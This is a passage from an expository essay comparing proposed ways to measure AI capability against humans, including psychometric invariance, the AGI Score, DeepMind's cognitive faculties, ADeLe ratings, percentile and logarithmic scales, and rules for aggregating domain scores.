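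Differences in difficulty between tests can produce separate factors even if the tests measure only one ability. For example, three models of increasing ability might score 20, 90 and 95 on an easy test and 10, 12 and 70 on a hard one. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but their scores correlate only about 0.57, because the easy test mostly separates the first two models and the hard test mostly separates the last two. Kearns's S-shaped curve should correct for some of this effect, so difficulty differences may not fully explain those factors. Still, none of these studies found a set of factors that clearly matches human abilities such as memory, visual processing and processing speed.

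### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

To compare machines with people, it isn't enough for both to take the same test. The test also has to work in the same way for both, a property called *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a standard definition, which we can write as:

P(answers | ability, group) = P(answers | ability)

A test is invariant between two groups if, once we know someone's level of ability, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. If two pupils are equally good at arithmetic but one has only just started to learn English, that pupil will probably get a lower score on a test of word problems in English. The test is not invariant between fluent speakers and beginners, because for beginners it partly measures English.

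Researchers usually check whether abilities divide the same way in people and AI systems by fitting a factor model to each group. A question with a loading of 0.8 among people and 0.2 among AI systems is a much weaker measure of that ability in AI systems. This check requires many systems, or many varied runs of the same one, because loadings can't be estimated from a single set of answers.

Much of the direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study in which Florian Dorner and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with statements that contradict each other, and their answers did not have the five-factor structure found in people. A test may not even measure the same traits in the same way from one model to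 another. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), researchers had four models answer a 44-item questionnaire as if they were particular people. Between any two models, 16 to 22 of the items had significantly different factor loadings.

Questionnaire scores may also fail to predict what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and models with better scores sometimes behaved worse.

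These results don't carry over directly to tests of ability. A model can describe itself as patient without being patient, but an ability test requires it to solve problems, such as equations. Even so, a test can be difficult for people and machines for different reasons.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave adapted psychological tests to ten models from 2025 and to small groups of people. In one test, participants search boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes they have already ruled out. The models received a full record of their earlier moves, which removed most of the need to remember. People scored 0.90 out of 1 without such a record and 0.98 with one, so remembering accounted for much of the difficulty for them. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version even with the record, so the test was measuring something other than memory in these models.

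People did better than GPT-5 on the picture version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern-completion puzzles, but worse on a text version. GPT-5 solved about 28% of the picture puzzles, while people in an earlier study had solved about 81%. On a multiple-choice version that used text, GPT-5 solved 54% and nine people solved 43%. Newer models may be much better with pictures, but these results show that a change of format can reverse a comparison between people and machines.

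In people, these puzzles are a good measure of g. Among the models, scores on the picture version correlated only 0.09 with average scores on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher. But the average across all the adapted tests correlated 0.86 with the standard benchmarks, so the models' scores still showed something like a general factor, even though many models did poorly on different things than people did.

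### Is it a category mistake to give machines human tests?

Sühr and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat a machine's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, for two reasons. First, test designers choose and calibrate questions using a particular human population, and language models don't belong to it. Second, the trait being tested may not exist in machines. Psychologists developed their ideas of personality and intelligence by observing people, who have bodies and social lives, and the important differences between machines may be of another kind.

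Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, makes the stronger claim that CHC theory is fundamentally incompatible with language models. If correct, this would be a serious problem for one proposed score for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human breadth and ability), which is based on CHC theory. Reddy's evidence is that two ways of marking the same answers gave conflicting results. One required an exact match with the expected answer, and the other used an AI model to judge whether the answer was correct.

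The paper contradicts itself too often to be good evidence:

- The abstract puts exact-match accuracy on knowledge questions near zero, then at 100% in the very next sentence. The tables show 100% for every model.
- In the example, a model gives the correct capital of France in a long sentence, so it fails the exact match and passes with the judge. The tables show the opposite pattern, with perfect exact-match scores and judge scores of 25–62%.
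- The printed instructions tell the judge to give 1.0 for a correct answer and also 1.0 for an incorrect one.
- The paper reports nine models but lists one of them twice.

Reddy treats the identical perfect scores as practically impossible, but the calculation assumes that the models had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. A scoring error is a more likely explanation. Ilić and Gignac could not fit CHC categories to their benchmark results, which is better evidence against applying human divisions of ability to machines, though the poor fit may be partly due to the benchmarks they used.

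The argument by Sühr and colleagues doesn't depend on Reddy's results. It is strongest against statements such as "this model has an IQ of 120", which place a machine on a scale that has meaning only for people. It is weaker against comparisons of performance, because if a machine and a mathematician try to prove the same theorem, we can check who succeeded without assuming that they used the same ability. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing scores on human tests can teach us something about what models can do.

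Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so his definition largely avoids the category mistake. But no benchmark can include every task in a domain, so a tester still has to infer how a machine would do on the rest. A person who can define 40 rare words probably knows thousands of others, because of how people learn vocabulary, but a machine's training data might have included those 40 definitions. So the tester needs to check separately whether a machine's scores on the chosen tasks predict its performance on new ones, as Krumdick and colleagues did with their 112 tasks.

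## Which lists of domains have been proposed as tests?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence depends on a list of domains, but doesn't include one. Four existing lists could be used. Bostrom drew up one himself by asking what an AI would need to be good at to gain power. Two teams of AI researchers started from the psychology of human abilities, and another team rated what thousands of test questions demand.

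### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom doubts that a single number could tell us much about a superintelligence. In his 2014 book he imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and points out that we would still have no idea what it could do. He therefore lists six kinds of task that matter strategically. A system that is good enough at one of them has what he calls a superpower:

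- **Intelligence amplification:** making itself more intelligent, for example by programming better AI
- **Strategizing:** planning and forecasting to reach distant goals, even against intelligent opponents
- **Social manipulation:** understanding people and persuading them
- **Hacking:** finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems
- **Technology research:** designing advanced technologies, such as new biotechnology
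- **Economic productivity:** doing intellectual work that earns money

A full superintelligence would have all six. A system that had only the first might still acquire the rest through an intelligence explosion.

Each superpower is a whole activity, so a tester could check directly whether a system can break into a bank's computers instead of guessing from puzzle scores. But Bostrom wasn't designing a benchmark, and he gives no tasks or scoring rules. The list also covers much less than "virtually all domains of interest". It leaves out composing music and recognising birds because they do little to help an AI gain power, so a machine could have all six superpowers and still be unable to compose well.

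### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in layers, and weights each at 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

They split each domain into smaller abilities, most of them worth between 1% and 4%, and the standard varies from one to the next:

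- **Science (2%):** A system gets 1% for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2% for two or more. A top mark in the AP exams, which American high school students take after advanced courses, is enough if the system hasn't memorised the answers.
- **Induction (4%):** The system solves private sets of Raven's matrices, half of the marks being for puzzles in words and half for puzzles in pictures. In each format it gets 1% if it reaches the human median and 2% if it reaches the 90th percentile.
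- **Avoiding made-up facts (4%):** The system must invent answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet. There is no partial credit.
- **Long-term memory storage (10%):** The system has to recall such things as a phone number, a story or a procedure in a new session, often after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.
- **Speed (10%):** There are ten kinds of simple task, worth 1% each. The system must be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends thinking counts.

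Many other abilities have only sample questions, and testers decide for themselves whether a system has passed, so two careful testers could give the same system different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues applied the method to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | nowhere |
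| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | induction, adapting to changed rules |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | made-up facts, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | visual reasoning, searching images, parts of perception and generation |
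| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement, part of voice |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | everywhere except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

Both models are now old, so the table is more useful for understanding the method than for judging current AI.

The totals depend heavily on which domains are on the list. The eight-ability version of CHC theory has no separate domains for mathematics or for reading and writing, the two on which GPT-5 scored highest. Dropping those two and weighting the other eight equally lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 46% and GPT-4's from 27% to 21%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they didn't want to assume that the abilities that matter most in people also matter most in AI systems, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the whole cognitive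 profile because a system could score 90% overall with zero on long-term memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia.

The domains also overlap. A system that is bad with images loses marks for visual processing, but also for working memory, speed and the half of induction that uses pictures. GPT-5's 3% for speed partly reflects how slowly it handled images and sound, so we can't use it to judge how quickly the model reasons about text.

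Strength in one domain can also hide weakness in another. A model that can take in a very long text can reread a whole conversation instead of remembering it, and a model with a search engine can look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". To avoid giving credit for them, they test long-term memory in a new session and often switch off search. They argue that rereading is no substitute for memory, even if it sometimes gets the job done, because it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, a test that included some week-long tasks would expose the weakness without a rule against workarounds.

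### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a system can accomplish rather than how. Ryan Burnell, who also led the first factor analysis of language models, wrote it with colleagues at Google DeepMind. They want to test each system as a whole, including any built-in tools. They acknowledge that a search engine could turn a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching, so they would at least let the people in the comparison group use the same tools.

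Their list has eight basic faculties:

- **Perception:** taking in information from the senses
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements and computer actions
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters
- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** keeping information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** knowing about and controlling one's own thinking, as when someone realises they are unsure of an answer
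- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the others at once.

The list draws on laboratory experiments, brain scans and studies of patients as well as on test scores, which helps explain why it treats attention and metacognition as separate domains while the AGI Score does not. Burnell and colleagues call it a starting point and admit that some boundaries are blurred. For example, people often count control of attention as an executive function, and it may be hard to test learning separately from memory. Given what Eisenberg and colleagues found about self-regulation, a score for executive functions would also need to come from many different tasks.

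They propose three steps for turning the list into a test. First, the system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be *held out*, meaning kept private so that no developer can train a system on them, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. Their difficulty should range from easy for people to the limits of human ability. They should also come in several formats, because a system may do well at multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answers.

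Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults with at least a high school education. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people the system beats in each faculty and report the results as a profile. The results aren't combined into a total, so beating 95% of people at reasoning, for instance, wouldn't make up for beating only 20% at social cognition.

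This is a better basis for comparing machines with people than the AGI Score, which often relies on fixed pass marks instead of giving people the same tasks. But Burnell and colleagues present profiles only of hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests, and many of the good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers.

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on April 16, 2026, with results due on June 1. Entrants could try their tests on leading AI models, but a winning test would still need results from a representative sample of people before it could contribute to a profile.

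### Rating what each question demands

A percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions happen to be. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to solve this problem by placing questions and AI systems on the same scales. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales:

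- 11 for cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds
- 5 for knowledge, such as natural science and everyday facts
- 2 for other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how long it takes

Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three examples of each level. The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Then 15 language models answered the questions.

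In a well-known question from child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look for the marble, one should answer the basket, because Sally doesn't know it has moved. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating this question 4 for understanding other minds, since answering it requires recognizing Sally's false belief, and 0 for quantitative reasoning, since there is nothing to calculate.

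The question should rate low for length, because the story takes seconds to read. It should also rate low for unusualness, because it appears in many textbooks, and a model that answers correctly may have seen it before. A separate measure covers how hard the answer is to guess. If the question offered only "basket" and "box", a guess would be wrong 50% of the time, compared with 75% for a question with four options.

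We would expect a model with an ability of 3 for understanding other minds and 5 for quantitative reasoning to get the Sally question wrong, because skill with numbers doesn't help with it. Other questions require no understanding of other minds. In one logic puzzle, every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E, and the model has to work out how A relates to E. The correct answer is that nothing follows. Zhou and colleagues suggest a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds, so someone with no social insight could still solve it.

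The Sally question also shows a weakness in the scales. Zhou and colleagues intended each level to be about ten times rarer than the one below, so that roughly one person in 1,000 could answer a level 4 question. But most children can answer this one by about age five, which should put it at level 1. The ratings come from comparing questions with the rubrics, not from counting how many people answer them correctly. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people, but all five had co-written the study, and agreement about how to apply a rubric doesn't show that its levels fit the population.

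### From ratings to predictions

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of natural science using only questions that demand at least as much of that knowledge as of anything else. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it would get half of the questions right.

This level was 4.3 for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If a tester repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, notes that one model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one. This may help explain why some studies find that AI systems can reason and others find that they can't.

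The ratings also help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success from a question's ratings. The AUROC measures how good these estimates are. It is the probability that the program gave a better chance to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

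| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numbers representing the words in the questions | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

These are averages in which the stronger models count for more. The ratings predict no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they gain an advantage as the questions become less familiar. This is useful evidence that the scales capture something general, even if their levels don't match the human population. Once the questions have ratings, training the program for one model also takes only about four seconds, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for the language model.

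Microsoft reports a higher figure, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This may be a mistake, because in the 2025 version of the study, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and it falls to 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. AUROC is also not the percentage of correct predictions.

The predictions were less reliable for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few questions were hard enough for it. A superintelligence would make this problem worse, because a system that gets nearly everything right produces hardly any failures to learn from.

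### Where the lists disagree

| | Superpowers | AGI Score | DeepMind | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | not listed | 10% of the total | measured across all faculties, but not one itself | left out |
| Learning | making itself more intelligent | mostly remembering new information | a basic faculty | forming concepts within one question |
| Social cognition | manipulating people | spread over several domains | a composite faculty | one scale, with few questions |
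| Creativity | part of technology research | listing ideas, making images | covered through other faculties | no scale of its own |
| Bodily skill | not listed | moving a mouse pointer | part of generation | left out |

**Speed.** Burnell and colleagues don't treat speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to record it for every kind of task, since a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time to respond. Zhou and colleagues leave speed out because they think we learn little about machines by measuring it. Recording the time for every task seems better than the AGI Score's separate domain for speed, because how quickly a system names a colour is a poor guide to how quickly it can design a bridge.

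**Learning.** Most of the AGI Score's tests of learning check whether a system remembers what somebody told it. DeepMind's list also includes learning from rewards, from practice and from watching others. The difference matters because a system could remember every chess game it had played without getting better at chess. ADeLe can't measure improvement over time, because it treats each question separately. This is one of the more serious gaps, since a superintelligence that couldn't learn on the job would soon be out of date.

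**Social cognition.** Hendrycks and colleagues test empathy as part of common sense, recognising emotions in faces as part of visual processing, and working out what others believe as part of reasoning. Only the last is scored separately, and it counts for just 2% of the total. The evidence that emotional intelligence is a broad ability in people supports making it a separate domain, as DeepMind does. ADeLe also has a scale for understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions contributed to the results because few existing benchmarks test it.

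**Creativity.** People often define a creative product as one that is both new and good, but Burnell and colleagues point out that judging whether something is good can be highly subjective. They prefer to test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as producing a variety of ideas. The AGI Score includes a similar test, in which the system lists as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. Neither approach would show whether a system could come up with a theory as original as Darwin's. ADeLe avoids subjective judgments by excluding tasks with more than one valid answer, but this also excludes most creative work. Judging actual discoveries and inventions would be a better test for superintelligence.

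**Bodily skill.** The only movement Hendrycks and colleagues test is that of a mouse pointer, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". DeepMind's list includes control of a body or robot but doesn't cover touch or smell in detail. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about grasping, leaving out movement also leaves out part of cognition. A tester could reduce the effect of hardware by giving a person and an AI system the same remote-controlled robot.

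### Beyond human level

The AGI Score and DeepMind's framework both measure progress towards human-level AI and would need changes to identify a superintelligence. Mathematics is worth 10% of the AGI Score, and full marks require skills such as competition algebra and multivariable calculus. A system that could settle every open problem in mathematics would get the same 10%. A perfect total means that a system matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult, not the best person in each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and propose no test for it.

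They also describe several kinds of AI that resemble Bostrom's superpowers. "Recursive AI" could do all AI research without human help, and "cyberwarfare AI" could attack power grids and banks. They say that some of these systems could arrive before AGI. If so, an AI could be strategically dangerous while still failing tests of memory or musical judgement, and a profile based on psychology might reveal little of that danger.

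DeepMind's profiles go further up the scale, but they stop at the best person in the sample. A system slightly better than everyone and one a thousand times better would both beat 100% of the people tested. A representative sample of a few thousand adults is also unlikely to include a leading physicist or a chess champion. To test for superintelligence, researchers would need harder tasks, a stronger comparison group, and rules for how large the lead must be and in how many domains.

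ADeLe's scales have no upper limit in principle. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the hardest questions into levels from 5 to 10 and above. By their rule of thumb, about one person in a billion could answer a question at level 10, or roughly eight people alive today. Probably nobody could answer a question at level 11, so researchers could no longer check the rating by testing people.

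## Better than whom, by how much, and in how many domains?

Even with good tasks for every domain, a tester still has to decide which people to compare a machine with, how far ahead of them it must be, and in how many domains. Each decision can change whether the same results qualify the machine as superintelligent.

### Choosing the people

OpenAI put GPT-4's score on the American bar exam at about the 90th percentile. A later analysis put it at the 69th percentile of test-takers, and at only the 48th among people who passed. In chess, the choice of comparison group doesn't matter, because the best programs beat everyone. In most domains, though, a system can be far ahead of the average adult, roughly level with the experts and still behind a few people at the top, so it's unclear whether to call it superhuman.

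Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, sort AI systems into five levels:

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile
- **Exceptional:** at least the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

A system can reach a given level of performance in one narrow task or across a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman but narrow. A system that is superhuman across a wide range of tasks counts as a superintelligence.

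The percentiles cover only adults who have the skill in question, which matters a great deal when few people have it. About 5.5 million people speak Finnish, so a program that understands Finnish as well as the median speaker is ahead of 99.97% of humanity, but on this scale it is only competent. Almost any specialized program would look superhuman if it were compared with everybody. Using only skilled people avoids that, but somebody has to decide who is skilled.

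Whether a program reaches the top level depends on a single person. If just one radiologist reads X-rays better than the program, the program isn't superhuman. If that radiologist retires, the program becomes superhuman without having improved.

A tester usually can't find the best person in the world and has to use the best person in a sample. The larger the sample, the better that person is likely to be. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the mean.) The 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean however many people take part.

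Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile for the strongest cognitive profile they describe. They accept that the sample maximum would be a somewhat stronger test, but point out that its uncertainty is difficult to quantify.

A system with this profile would beat 99% of the sample in all ten faculties. How many people could do the same depends on how strongly the faculties correlate. If they were independent, a person's chance of matching it would be 1 in 10²⁰, so probably nobody could. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000, which would mean tens of thousands of people worldwide. Since human abilities correlate, this profile probably describes a very gifted person and falls well short of "greatly exceeds".

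### Teams and tools

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, to finish in a tenth of the time or less, and to do this in virtually all domains. On this view, a system that only matched human experts in every domain would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

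The experts in this comparison may use only the technology and culture of 2010. Genewein and colleagues include this condition because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared with an AI should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. This approach doesn't work if the tool is the system being tested, because a person who can copy the system's answers will never be far behind it.

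Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition based on this, under which a system would be superintelligent if it did equally well with and without the help of a large group of people. They prefer the first definition, partly because this one could be much harder to meet.

The preferred comparison is clear but nearly impossible to carry out. A ten-year trial with 20,000 experts, at $100,000 each per year, would cost $20 billion for one task. A tester could instead use problems that a whole research field has already failed to solve in a decade, but only some domains have such problems.

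*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a more practical comparison with teams of experts who have the same budget and tools as the machine. It also allows the best existing automated systems to serve as the comparison group. Oddly, two equally capable superintelligences would then each prevent the other from qualifying.

| Comparison group | Proposed by | Standard | What it defines |
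|---|---|---|---|
| Well-educated adults | Hendrycks and colleagues | match them | AGI |
| Adults with at least a high school education | Burnell and colleagues | beat 99% in each faculty | the strongest profile on the way to AGI |
| Adults with the relevant skill | Morris and colleagues | beat all of them | superintelligence |
| Teams of experts | Chojecki | a statistically clear lead | superintelligence |
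| Tens of thousands of experts | Genewein and colleagues | beat them reliably and ten times faster | superintelligence |

A definition of superintelligence can require a smaller margin if it compares the machine with a stronger group. A machine that narrowly beats 20,000 cooperating experts is far ahead of any one of them, at least on tasks where cooperation helps.

### A scale for rare abilities

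Percentiles are a poor measure of a large lead because they stop at 100. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use a logarithmic scale instead. A question's level is:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer the question correctly, and B is the base of the scale, so one person in B to the power L can answer a question at level L. If B is 10, one person in 10 can answer a question at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and one in 100,000 at level 5. The 99th and 99.99th percentiles, which look almost the same, are at levels 2 and 4.

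The best person in the world at something is one in 8 billion, which is level 9.9. (The rule of thumb for ADeLe gives levels about one higher, with one person in a billion at level 10.) On a bell curve, this person would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to a score of about 195 on an IQ test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

There are several reasons not to trust the upper part of the scale:

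- **Samples are too small.** The human data come from sources such as international school tests, open reasoning tests and a large British health study. If 10,000 people try a one-in-a-million question and a one-in-a-billion question, probably nobody will answer either, so the results can't show which is harder.
- **A language model fills in the rest of the world.** It receives the question, the success rate in the sample and a description of the people tested. It then estimates the worldwide rate, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and so on. Romero and colleagues checked this method by predicting the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup, and the errors were low for their best prompts. But this check says little about people unlike anyone in the samples, or about one-in-a-billion abilities.
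- **The base is uncertain.** Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each ability. If B were 3 instead of 10, level 5 would mean one person in 243, and the best person alive would be near level 20.8.
- **The bell curve may be wrong.** Suppose the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate. About 35 people would then reach the score expected of only one. If it is 10% smaller, the chance of reaching that score falls to about one in a trillion.

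The scale also measures how rare a performance is rather than how good it is. The fastest sprinter in the world is at level 9.9 but may finish only a few hundredths of a second ahead of the runner-up. Above level 9.9, as at the top of ADeLe's scales, there are no people to test, so checking a machine's level would require tasks that can be scored without human answers.

### A clear lead can be a small one

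Chojecki measures the lead over human teams differently. For each family of tasks, the margin is:

m = (machine's average score − experts' average score) / standard error

The standard error shows how much chance could affect the measured difference. It equals the standard deviation of the differences on individual tasks, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests requiring a margin of at least 2 standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance if the machine and the experts were equally good.

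This shows that the machine is ahead, but not that it is far ahead. Suppose a machine averages 81% and the experts 80%, and the differences on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 point and the margin is 1 standard error, so the machine fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is half a point and the margin is 2 standard errors, so it passes. The lead is one point in both cases, and whether the machine "greatly exceeds" the experts should not depend on the number of tasks.

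A better rule would set a minimum lead that matters in practice, such as half as many errors or a tenth of the time. The tester would then use enough tasks to be confident that the true lead is at least that large. Percentage points alone are a bad unit for measuring the lead, because going from 98% to 99% correct halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. Elsewhere in the paper, Chojecki deals with this by measuring progress in odds. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds of success, from 9:1 to 19:1, while going from 50% to 55% raises them by only about a fifth.

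A tester also has to decide how much the machine may spend. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, while online workers averaged 64%. It tried each puzzle 1,024 times at an estimated cost of $3,000 per puzzle, whereas a person would do one for about $5. A tester might ignore that cost when asking what AI can do at all, but not when asking whether AI would replace the workers. Chojecki requires the same price limits for the AI and the humans.

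### Five rules for the same ten scores

Once we have a result for each domain, we need a rule for combining them. On the AGI Score, GPT-5 got 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10. The zero was for long-term memory storage. The table shows the results of applying five rules to these scores, and what those results would be if the zero became a 1.

| Rule | GPT-5 | With 1 out of 10 for memory storage |
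|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57% | 58% |
| Median | 50% | 50% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| Domains at 90% or above | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A tiny improvement in memory raises the geometric mean from zero to almost half, while the arithmetic mean barely moves and the number of strong domains stays the same. Someone tracking progress with the geometric mean would report a breakthrough even though the median hadn't changed.

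Hendrycks and colleagues compute their total score as a mean. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a much stricter rule. A system's score in each family of abilities is its worst result on any battery of tests in that family, and it must pass a threshold in every family to reach a level. GPT-5 would not reach any level that required some long-term memory.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses a dominance rule. A superhuman system must outperform a representative human player in at least one game and do no worse in any other. Experts must also judge its play to be no worse than average in every game. This rule doesn't require weighting the games, but it is far weaker than Bostrom's definition because a machine could qualify by being better than the human player in one game and equal in the rest.

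Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because we regard people as generally intelligent even though they fail at some tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues class every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead proposes several levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. More levels would describe partial progress better, but a tester would still need to say which level counts as "virtually all".

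### When strength can make up for weakness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the mean is misleading because it lets strength in one domain hide failure in another. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

overall score = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p nears 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls further, it approaches the lowest score. A lower p therefore gives weak domains more influence.

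Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, compared with a mean of 58% in Fourati's version of the data. GPT-4 gets 7%, compared with a mean of 27%.

These scores still depend on choices that are hard to justify. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16%. Using one thousandth would give about 31%, and one billionth about 8%. The overall score also depends on the range of p. GPT-5 scores almost nothing when p is negative, so averaging only from 0 to 1 would nearly double its overall score to about 45%.

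Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and the scores on an easier set of puzzles might have been closer to 58%.

The basic objection to the mean is still good, but whether strength can make up for weakness depends on the task. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success with one ability and an independent 10% chance with another. It will succeed 9% of the time if the task requires both abilities and 91% of the time if either is enough. This is why rereading may make up for poor memory in a short conversation but not in a long project.

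Fourati says that in people, extreme imbalance between abilities usually goes with impairment instead of high general intelligence. But a blind mathematician would score 0 for visual processing, and therefore 0 overall if the scores were combined by taking the minimum or the geometric mean. That would be an absurd measure of the mathematician's intelligence, though a reasonable measure of whether they can do every task that sighted people can.

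Results under strict rules also depend on how finely we divide the domains. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, but 0 for one part of it, adapting to changed rules. If that part were its own domain, GPT-5 would have a second zero. Dividing a domain further can never raise the minimum and will often lower it, so a sufficiently detailed list would give almost any system or person a score of zero.

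### The coverage rule

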